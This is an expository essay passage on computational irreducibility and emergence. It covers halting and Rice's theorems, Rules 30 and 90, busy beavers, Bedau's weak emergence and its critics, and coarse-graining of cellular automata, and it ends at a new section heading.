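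A deterministic computer can be unpredictable when it interacts with the world. A robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice, and the software may amplify a slight difference in brightness into a different turn at the next corner. To predict the robot's path, someone would have to know its surroundings about as precisely as its sensors register them.

### Questions that no single method can answer

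Knowing a program and its input exactly eliminates measurement error, but it does not provide a general method for predicting what programs will eventually do. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever halts.

Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, together with an input for it, and always determine correctly whether that program halts or runs for ever on that input. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H's verdict is "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if the verdict is "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang,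 2026) points out that more computing power would not help, because the contradiction has nothing to do with speed.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader theorem. It covers any property of what a program computes, such as "outputs n + 1 for every n" or "never outputs a negative number", that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can always tell whether a given program has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time.

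Rice's proof turns any such procedure into a test for halting. We can assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property; if it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" swapped. We then choose a program G that has the property. To test whether a program P halts on an input w, we write a new program that first runs P on w, discards the result, and then runs G on the new program's own input. If P halts on w, the new program computes exactly what G computes, so it has the property. If P never halts on w, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could always detect the property would therefore show whether P halts on w, which Turing had proved no procedure can always do.

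The two theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program. Zhang stresses that some individual cases can still be solved. A procedure might give correct answers for most of the programs people write and return "don't know" for the rest. The theorems also do not rule out answering questions with a time limit, since running a program for a thousand steps shows whether it halts within a thousand steps.

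People can also prove things about particular programs, but any fixed set of axioms is too weak to prove how some programs behave. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, reports a Turing machine with 372 states that never halts, though proving this requires stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

### Machines with finite memory

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it is deterministic and takes no outside input, it must either halt or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps. Once it repeats a state, it cycles for ever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle, because a machine that hasn't halted after 2ⁿ steps never will.

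Running a deterministic machine until it repeats itself is rarely practical. A machine with 64 bits of state has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible states, so at a billion steps a second it can take about 585 years to repeat. With ten more bits, it can take about 600,000 years. The number of possible states for one kilobyte of memory has 2,467 digits.

Some machines that take this long to repeat are still easy to predict. A 64-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one at each step goes through every possible state before it repeats, yet anyone can see that it will contain one million after a million steps. The difficulty of predicting a run therefore depends less on its length than on whether there is a quicker way to find the result than carrying out every step.

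### Rule 90 and Rule 30

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than it takes to run it. Definitions of weak emergence use the same idea.

Two relatives of Rule 110 show the contrast. They use the same kind of row but update the cells differently. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its left and right neighbours differ. Under Rule 30, it becomes 1 if its left neighbour differs from the OR of the cell itself and its right neighbour. Starting from a single 1, with 0s on both sides for ever, the first rows are:

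| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut for finding a cell's value without running all the earlier steps. At step t, the cell at distance d from the centre is 1 exactly when t + d is even and every 1 in the binary form of (t + d)/2 has a 1 in the same position in the binary form of t. A person could use this formula to work out any cell in row one billion by hand.

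Nobody has found anything comparable for the middle column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for proofs about it. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists three questions, each worth $10,000: whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth entry takes work at least proportional to n. Proving that last bound would establish only a weak form of irreducibility. Direct simulation updates a number of cells that grows as n², so a very large shortcut could still exist even if the work must grow at least as fast as n.

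All three questions were open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page on the amateur research site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. Wolfram's team has computed a billion entries of the column, and they look random, but according to the page this proves nothing.

Mathematicians know a fair amount about Rule 30 that they did not learn by running it. Every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge of the pattern repeats with a period that is a power of 2. These periods grow quickly, and the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The middle column gets further from both edges with every row, so the regularity at the edges has not helped anyone predict it.

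Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the middle column can never settle permanently on 0 or on 1. The proof applies the rule sideways. Anyone who knows the right half of a row and all the future values of its middle cell can deduce the left half, one cell at a time. If the middle cell stays constant forever, the left half must contain infinitely many 1s, unless the whole row is 0. A pattern that grew from a single 1 never contains infinitely many. The proof thus establishes a fact about infinitely many steps without running any of them. But it rules out only a constant column, and Condrey leaves open whether the column could end up repeating with period two.

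*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) also rules out some easy shortcuts. It shows that a device with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and then output the nth entry of the column. A larger device, or one with extra memory, might still work.

### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run on an initially blank tape before it halts. The maximum is S(n), and the record-holding machines are called *busy beavers*. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem for these machines. Any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps would never halt.

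Some individual values of S(n) are known. For one to four states, they are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, according to an account quoted in *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870* (Mill, 2024). Since 1990 people had conjectured that this was the maximum, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved it. To show that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting, the collaboration enumerated 181,385,789 machines and decided whether each one halts, in a proof that a computer has checked (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

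The table for the five-state champion has only ten entries, so very little needs to go into a machine for it to run for a very long time. It would be natural to take the champion as an example of irreducibility too, but it isn't one. The mathematician Pascal Michel showed in the 1990s that it follows a short arithmetical rule. From time to time the machine returns to its starting state beside an unbroken block of x 1s, and what happens next depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3:

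- If the remainder is 0, the next block has 5x/3 + 6 symbols.
- If the remainder is 1, the next block has 5(x − 1)/3 + 9 symbols.
- If the remainder is 2, the machine soon halts.

Starting from a blank tape, where x is 0, the blocks have lengths 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last length leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. Fourteen small calculations replace 47 million steps, and similar formulas give the exact number of steps between consecutive blocks.

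The six-state champion, which dates from June 2025, is a stronger example of the same point. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the numbers involved are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. No computer could run the machine to the end, so people needed a shortcut to learn that it halts.

In November 2026, nobody yet knew whether any six-state machine beats it. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* describes one obstacle, a machine called Antihydra that researchers discovered in June 2024. In effect, Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if at any point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about as often as heads and tails, this will almost certainly never happen, but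 nobody has proved it. Antihydra is fully specified and takes no input, yet its long-term behaviour is an unsolved problem in number theory.

### Proving that there is no shortcut

Some claims of irreducibility are theorems. Turing's halting argument also works with a time limit. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program halts within t steps, for any t, and always needed noticeably fewer than t steps to do so. Another program could then run this predictor on itself and, with steps to spare, do the opposite of what it predicted. So no general method can predict every program noticeably faster than running it. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved results of this kind in 1965, without relying on unproved assumptions. Like the halting theorem, these results rule out a method that works for all programs, but they don't show that a particular system such as Rule 30 lacks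 a shortcut.

Evidence that a particular system is hard to predict usually depends on unproved assumptions. Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal used a simulation that was exponentially slower than the original computation, so predicting Rule 110 a given number of steps ahead might still have been easy. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a simulation with only a polynomial slowdown. They concluded that predicting a cell of Rule 110 t steps ahead is *P-complete*, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If many processors working in parallel could make the prediction in a time that grows only as a power of log t, they could speed up every polynomial-time problem in the same way. Most theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, a single processor might predict Rule 110 with fewer operations than the roughly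 t² that simulation takes, for example t^1.5.

Conjectures that there is no shortcut have a mixed record. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n² operations on single digits. Around 1960, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better, but within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that takes about n^1.58. Others later reduced this to n·log n, which two leading researchers had conjectured to be the limit. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a result by an OpenAI model that goes below n·log n.

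The most consequential failure so far is that of the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999 as the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A stronger version, for conditions with more than three variables each, implied that as the conditions get longer, no method stays much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. Many other hardness results relied on one of the two. For example, finding k people who all know each other in a group of n by checking every set of k people takes time of about n to the power k. If the hypothesis was true, no method could reduce that exponent to something that grows more slowly than k.

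The main evidence for such conjectures was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field had no tools for proving strong hardness results outright. He added that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version of the hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In about 2024, his co-blogger Bill Gasarch drafted a similar assessment of *3SUM*, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. He wrote that the long record of failed attempts was "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He later published the draft as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), saying in the introduction that it was dated and that this was the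 point.

A program that solves a 3-SAT problem by trying every setting in turn is a deterministic process made of very simple steps. Many experts believed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that finding the program's final answer would always take an exponential amount of work. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis, which also refuted its strong version. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm that also counts how many settings satisfy the conditions. Decades of failure to find a shortcut are therefore weaker evidence of irreducibility than they seemed.

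The halting theorem, Rice's theorem and the theorem about fast-forwarding do not depend on the refuted hypothesis, and the new algorithms provide no shortcut for Rule 30. Computational Complexity also notes that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its implications false. Finding k mutual acquaintances may be just as hard as people thought, but the argument for thinking so relied on the hypothesis. The new methods also don't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

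A process can also be reducible in the mathematical limit even though the shortcut saves no work at any input size anyone will ever meet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. A claim of irreducibility should therefore specify how much work a shortcut would have to save and on what size of problem.

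### Bugs in very short programs

Someone could know every rule of a program small enough to write on an index card, test dozens of inputs and still be wrong about what it does. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram searched exhaustively through small Turing machines for those that add 1 to a binary number. One machine with three states gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 6, but turns 7 into 9. Another works up to 14, but turns 15 into 20. A four-state machine is correct for every input up to 62, but turns 63 into 72. Other machines Wolfram tested seem to work until a particular input, 151 in one case, sends them into an endless loop. An expression in a minimal programming notation shows no sign of stopping after 100,000 steps, but halts after 137,356,329.

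Wolfram attributes such surprises to computational irreducibility, which means that no analysis of a system can do better than running it. He argues that irreducibility affects almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, an idea he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. The principle is a broad hypothesis, and the adding machines are poor evidence for it, because Wolfram himself explains how the first one fails. When the binary form of the input ends in 111, the head makes extra movements on its way back and writes the wrong digits. Anyone who knows this can predict, without running the machine, that it will fail at 7, 15, 23 and every eighth number after that. The surprise came from extrapolating from too few cases rather than from irreducibility.

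Wolfram also argues that there would be no point in running a program if we could foresee everything it would do, so any program worth running must contain something unforeseeable. This is true of the program's particular output, but much less so of its general behaviour. An accountant runs a payroll program because she doesn't know this month's total, though she may know that it will be the sum of each person's hours multiplied by their rate. Wolfram accepts that even an irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", or features that people can predict. For example, seventeen of his two-state machines add 1 correctly to every number, and he shows how to prove this for all of them by mathematical induction. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that would recognise every correct adding machine, but it doesn't prevent us from proving that these seventeen are correct.

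## Is an emergent property anything more than its parts?

A circuit of 36 NAND gates can add numbers, although no single gate can. The NAND table and the wiring diagram are enough to work out what the circuit will do. Philosophers disagree about whether every property of a whole follows from its parts in this way. Supporters of strong emergence think some properties do not, while supporters of weak emergence think they all do, although working some of them out takes a full simulation.

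### Strong emergence

*Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) begins with the purest form of the opposite view, which Broad calls Pure Mechanism. On this view there is one kind of stuff and one kind of change, which is movement. A single law governs how any two particles affect each other, and a single rule combines the effects of many pairs. The classical theory of gravity comes very close to this. Someone who knows how strongly any two bodies attract each other can calculate the total pull on a planet in a system of any size by adding the separate pulls, taking their directions into account.

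Broad considered a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of how the parts behave separately and in other arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, which quotes this definition, adds that Broad still thought the parts and their arrangement completely determine the property, so the same parts in the same arrangement always produce it. But the law linking the arrangement to the property would be a basic fact, which scientists could learn only by observing a whole of that kind.

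The view lost popularity soon after Broad wrote, as quantum mechanics began to explain chemistry, and molecular biology began to explain life. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for new fundamental powers of this kind.

Computers are the hardest case for strong emergence because they are so close to Pure Mechanism. An engineer can learn a gate's whole truth table by testing it alone, and gates combine only by composition. If a chess program had a strongly emergent influence on its own moves, being part of the program would have to make some gate output 1 where its table gives 0. Gates do sometimes give wrong outputs, but engineers trace these faults to causes like heat, manufacturing defects and stray radiation.

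This argument covers only behaviour. Some philosophers think that conscious experience is strongly emergent but has no effect on anything physical. Even if that were true of a computer, every gate in it could still follow its table exactly. An odd consequence of this view is that people's experiences play no part in causing them to believe that they have experiences.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) criticises a version of strong emergence in which a property of the whole acts directly on the parts, with a power that does not come from the parts' combined powers. He calls this "uncomfortably like magic", because it is hard to see where else such a power could come from. He also found little sign that scientists used the idea. Its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, then about 25 years old.

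The lack of evidence for forces that appear only in certain complex arrangements is a better objection than the charge that such forces would be magic. Any fundamental force is unexplained in the sense that nothing deeper accounts for it, and the basic equations of physics have room for additional forces, so a force of this kind would not contradict them. One could also argue that nobody has measured brains or cells closely enough to rule such forces out. That argument is much less plausible for a digital computer, because engineers specify every gate and can compare the machine's behaviour with a gate-by-gate simulation.

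### Properties that we can derive only by simulation

Weak emergence requires no new powers. Bedau defines it for a system of small parts whose states change according to a rule. A large-scale property that consists entirely of facts about those states is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation".

A closed, deterministic system has only one external condition, its starting state. If the system is open, the external conditions also include everything that enters from outside, and if it has chance events, they include the outcome of each event. Simulating the system means applying D repeatedly under these conditions.

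Bedau illustrates this with the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. Three cells form a vertical line, the fourth is to the right of the top one, and the fifth is to the left of the middle one. At the first step, the middle cell dies because it has four live neighbours, and two new cells appear on the left, so six are alive.

The rules allow a pattern's number of live cells to grow for ever, as a glider gun's does, or to stop growing. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out which happens here is to run the pattern. It changes irregularly and throws out gliders until step 1,103, when it settles down with 116 live cells. The gliders keep travelling outwards, while everything else stays still or blinks within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

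The run is not quite enough to answer the question, because no run covers all future steps. A short proof completes the answer. The still shapes will never change, the blinking ones repeat every two steps, and the gliders are moving away with nothing in their path. "Only by simulation" must therefore mean that every derivation includes a simulation but can also include other reasoning.

Bedau holds that the need to simulate is a fact about the system, not a human weakness. Simulation is necessary if no other derivation exists, much as a number is prime if it has no smaller factors except 1, whether or not anyone has looked for them. He imagines a calculator with superhuman powers, like the one the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described. It would get through the 1,103 steps far faster than we could, but it would still have to go through them. In a later paper, *Is Weak Emergence Just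 in the Mind?* (2008), Bedau calls this "crawling the causal web".

Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R-pentomino's fate can't be derived without simulation. His evidence is empirical, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows that failure to find a shortcut can be misleading. Any single pattern also has a trivial shortcut, which is to store the answer in advance, as chess programs do for endgames. The definition makes sense only if it excludes stored answers, for instance by requiring a method that works for a wide range of starting patterns. Bedau points out that the halting theorem rules out a method that works for every Game of Life pattern, but this doesn't show how much work the R-pentomino in particular requires.

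In 2008 the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed treating emergence as a matter of degree, measured by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. The R-pentomino's fate would then be much more emergent than that of a pattern that settles after five steps. Hovda acknowledged that this amount depends on the formal language we use and on what we count as a step, a difficulty that Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) discusses in *Setting the Demons Loose*. A step could be the update of a single cell or of the whole grid. Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, stores what blocks of cells turn into and reuses the results, so it can jump millions of steps ahead in repetitive patterns. To measure emergence in Hovda's way, we have to decide whether such a jump counts as one step or millions.

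### How precise does a prediction have to be?

Bedau relies on computational irreducibility to guarantee that nobody can predict a weakly emergent property without simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi's main objection is that irreducibility rules out only predictions that have to be right in all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision.

One of his examples is a colony that starts with a single bacterium. Every bacterium divides in two in each generation and none die. Three programs can work out how many there are after n generations:

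| Program | Method | Operations | If n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add one for every bacterium present, generation by generation | 2ⁿ − 1 additions | 1,023 |
| B | Double the total in each generation | n doublings | 10 |
| C | Calculate 2ⁿ by repeated squaring | About log n multiplications | 4 |

A imitates the colony most closely, but B reaches the same result with far less work, and C skips most of the generations. Suppose C did not exist and no program could do better than B. By one common definition, B would be irreducible, because no other program's running time would grow more slowly as n increases. But this definition ignores constant factors. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds a fourth program, B′. Its running time also grows in proportion to n, but it does much more work in each generation. The definition treats B and B′ as equally efficient, yet B always finishes first and could be used to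 predict the output of B′. For fewer than about ten generations, even A is faster than B′.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if nobody can find its exact outcome in a reasonable time, but an approximate answer may still be easy to get. Computer scientists have fast ways to find good but imperfect solutions to many such problems, and Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which an amoeba also found solutions like these.

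Meteorologists already grade predictions on a scale. They use the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Suppose it rains ten days in a row, and two forecasters each get six of the days right. The one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66, and the one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48.

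Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If predictions must be completely accurate, every physical system, even a pendulum, is emergent because no real prediction meets that standard. If approximate predictions are good enough, irreducibility does not rule out prediction. Someone might predict roughly where a pinball will go without tracing every bounce, so whether its position is emergent would depend on how accurate a prediction people want.

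The best reply on Bedau's behalf is that exact predictions are ordinary in digital systems. We can predict the adder's exact output, or the value of any cell in row one billion of Rule 90. Requiring exactness therefore does not make every digital system emergent, and it still distinguishes Rule 90 from Rule 30, for which nobody knows a comparable shortcut. Many questions also have no approximate answer, such as whether a program will delete a certain file. And nobody knows how to answer the question about the R-pentomino's growth without the run, even though that question is not especially precise, since it ignores where the cells are.

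This reply defends the idea that some exact facts about digital systems may be weakly emergent, but it does not extend to pinball or the weather. Even for digital systems, someone may be able to give useful probabilities for a question they can't answer with certainty, so irreducibility alone does not show that a system is unpredictable in practice.

### Real patterns

Bedau's definition has a different problem with randomness. It counts a patternless scatter of cells as weakly emergent if nobody can derive it without simulation, although this is hardly what people mean by emergence. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore also requires the large-scale state to be *compressible*, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list.

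She takes this condition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns", in which he asks when a high-level pattern is real and not merely apparent. Dennett argues that a pattern is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every point. For example, we can describe a glider by its position and direction. We can then predict that it will be 250 cells further along its diagonal after 1,000 steps, provided nothing gets in its way. Dennett also imagines a vast Game of Life pattern that works as a chess computer. An observer who realised this could predict a great deal about the cells by looking for good chess moves.

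Dennett allowed descriptions that are sometimes wrong, and thought that people's purposes determine how much error is acceptable. Two people could therefore find different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. Berenstain thinks this makes the reality of patterns depend too much on human interests. She prefers James Ladyman and Don Ross's stricter account, which requires a pattern to extend to cases nobody has observed and to carry information that other patterns do not. Many curves fit past share prices, but most are useless for predicting future ones. An "object" consisting of Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower fails the second requirement, because treating them as one thing tells us nothing we couldn't learn from each separately.

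To make prediction easier, a description has to be quick to use as well as short. Berenstain proposes measuring compressibility by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A few lines of code can produce a billion entries of Rule 30's middle column, so the column is extremely compressible by this measure, even though it looks random. But the code doesn't help anyone find the billionth entry without running it.

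The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that the existence of a large-scale pattern does not show that it has causal power of its own. The pattern might be only a convenient way to describe the parts. This is a serious objection to calling weak emergence a deep feature of reality, but it doesn't affect what a computer will do, because its logic gates give the same outputs whether or not a chess strategy is anything more than the gates.

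### Shorter descriptions that still predict

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence as requiring, at a minimum, that coarse-graining gives a shorter description that still predicts the system's behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking the position and speed of each molecule. Under this definition, an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, so a language model does not show emergence just by suddenly gaining an ability as it grows.

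*Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) proposes a similar criterion, that a process is emergent if it is better expressed at a coarser scale. A blank patch of the Game of Life can be described even more briefly than a glider, so the paper also introduces a numerical measure that distinguishes the two.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, many simple parts produce complex structure by following simple rules. For example, quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, a collective effect of its atoms that did not arise through design or selection. A knowledge-in system gets much of its structure from a complex environment through evolution, learning or training, which can adjust each part individually. Organisms, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems.

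The distinction matters for the claim that an AI system is just simple operations. The rules of the Game of Life and five live cells are enough to produce the R-pentomino's debris. But besides multiplication and addition, a language model's answers depend heavily on structure that training has taken from vast amounts of text and stored in the weights.

For the same reason, Krakauer and colleagues think good performance is weak evidence of emergence in a language model. Training may have programmed the skill into the weights piece by piece. To show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find summary variables that explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. One candidate is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as suggestive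 but incomplete, partly because another study concluded that the representation was a large "bag of heuristics", and so perhaps not very compressed.

### Harder and easier to predict at the same time

On Bedau's definition, emergence makes prediction harder. On Krakauer and colleagues' definition, it makes prediction easier. The two definitions give different verdicts on several systems:

| What we want to know | Do we have to simulate the parts? | Is there a shorter description that predicts it? |
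|---|---|---|
| The sum from a four-bit adder | No | Yes, arithmetic |
| The nth entry in Rule 30's middle column | Apparently | None known |
| Whether the R-pentomino grows for ever | Apparently | None known |
| The share of cells still alive long after a random start in the Game of Life | Apparently | Yes, once someone has measured it |

The adder meets Krakauer and colleagues' minimum condition but not Bedau's definition, although Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent. Rule 30's column seems to meet only Bedau's definition. The last row shows how a single system can satisfy both, because a large-scale fact may be very hard to derive from the rule for the parts yet easy to predict from other large-scale facts that people have learned by watching the system.

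Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, studied the Game of Life. Simple large-scale models easily predicted its overall properties once he had fitted them to simulation data, but a model meant to derive those properties from the small scale failed.

A short calculation illustrates how such a model can fail. Suppose that a fraction p of all cells is alive, and that each cell's neighbours are alive or dead independently of one another. The fraction alive at the next step is then

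56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶.

The first term covers cells with exactly three live neighbours, which will be alive at the next step whether or not they are alive now. The second covers live cells with exactly two. If p starts at 0.5 and we apply the formula repeatedly, it settles at about 0.37, but in actual runs on a large grid only about 3% of cells remain alive. The formula's estimate is too high because it treats neighbours as independent, when the surviving cells are mostly in small clumps, such as two-by-two blocks, with wide empty areas between them.

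Schmickl's title describes this kind of failure as strong emergence, but it is not strong emergence in Broad's sense, because the failure is in the shortcut. A full simulation that uses only the rule for single cells gives the right answer.

Bedau describes a richer example, a computer model by Norman Packard in which agents search for resources, reproduce and pass on their genes with mutations. In one version, the mutation rate could also evolve. Bedau reasoned that a population needs more mutation when it must discover new strategies and less when it has good ones to preserve. To test this, the researchers scrambled the genes that control behaviour in every agent at once. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then returned to its earlier level as the population recovered. By reasoning about the needs of the population as a whole, Bedau correctly predicted which way the mutation rate would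 move, even though nobody could have listed the individual births and deaths without running the model.

### When "emergent" explains nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, thinks people often use the word "emergence" as if it were an explanation. In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, he points out that a common definition, high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything above the level of individual quarks. Calling a market crash "an emergent phenomenon" therefore explains it no better than saying it isn't a quark.

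*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the word "emergent" does convey information, because calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon conveys more than calling it a phenomenon. This is true, since the word implies, for example, that consciousness comes from the interaction of parts that are not themselves conscious. But that classifies consciousness without explaining it. Calm days on the stock market emerge from the interactions of traders just as crashes do, so calling a crash emergent doesn't explain why it happened on one day and not another.

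To explain a stock market crash, someone has to describe how the parts interacted to produce it and what would have happened if they had interacted differently. Perhaps many investors had bought shares with borrowed money, so when prices fell they had to sell, which pushed prices down further. If so, crashes should tend to be milder when investors have borrowed less, which economists can check.

Calling the low density of live cells in the Game of Life "emergent" is similarly uninformative. The explanation that survivors form clumps is much better, because anyone with a computer can test it. If we move all the cells of a large grid to random positions after every step, no clump can last, and the share of live cells should settle near 37% instead of 3%.

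## When can the whole be predicted without tracing every part?

People often predict a complicated system correctly without tracing every part. Sometimes they rely on summary variables that follow their own rules, as engineers do when they use pressure to calculate how water flows. In other cases, they design the system so that they can prove every run will have a particular property. Either method can work even when nobody knows how to predict the system's detailed behaviour.

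### Replacing blocks of cells with single cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for summary variables in the 256 cellular automata of the same type as Rules 30, 90 and 110. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so no other block can affect the result.
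3. Choose a table, called a projection, that replaces each possible block with a single symbol. Some different blocks must share a symbol, so some information disappears.
4. Check that the symbols are enough to predict the next symbols. If two sets of three blocks look the same in symbols, their middle blocks must also end up with the same symbol.

A projection that passes the check gives a new automaton, and each of its steps covers N steps of the old one. Its forecasts are exact, because running the old rule for N × t steps and then converting the row to symbols gives the same result as converting first and running the new rule for t steps.

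Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three, then replaced each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0.

If three neighbouring cells all become 1 in the same step, the five cells that determined them must all have been 1. If the middle cell of the five had been 0, exactly one of its neighbours would have been 1, and that neighbour, being next to a 0, would have become 0. So the middle cell was 1. A 1 stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, so the cells on either side of the middle one were 1, and therefore the outer two were as well. Three 1s in a row can therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full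 at the start.

With full blocks written as 1s and all others as 0s, this is Rule 128, under which a run of 1s loses one from each end at every step. A run of 21 full blocks therefore shrinks to one block after 30 steps of Rule 146 and disappears after 33, whatever the other blocks contain.

This forecast leaves out nearly everything else about the pattern. Changing a block that isn't full, without filling it, can have effects that spread through the detailed pattern without limit but cannot affect the forecast. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, so the example shows only that a system can look irreducible and still obey a simple rule at a larger scale.

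Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working projection for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 is among the sixteen for which they found none. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspect they lacked the computing power to try large enough blocks. They succeeded with Rule 184, a model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. The projection groups cells into blocks of two and records only whether each block contains no cars, one or two. The resulting three-symbol automaton shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where there are jams.

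Rule 110 is universal, so no method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. One of its projections relies on the pattern 01010, which may occur in the starting row but never afterwards. That prediction is correct but not very informative. Albert and Culik designed a universal automaton with fourteen cell states that provides a better example. Their design leaves part of the rule open. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells in the unspecified situations keep their present state, and then found a projection onto four symbols that never change. The symbols represent three kinds of permanent structure and leave out the more complicated activity around them.

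Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every automaton has a projection if the blocks are large enough, because the table for large blocks is much less random than most tables of the same size. They support this with numerical experiments rather than a proof, and many of the projections they count are uninformative, like the one for 01010. Their results still support Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. The rule determines which projections work, and people can choose among those based on what they want to know.

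### Summaries that mostly work

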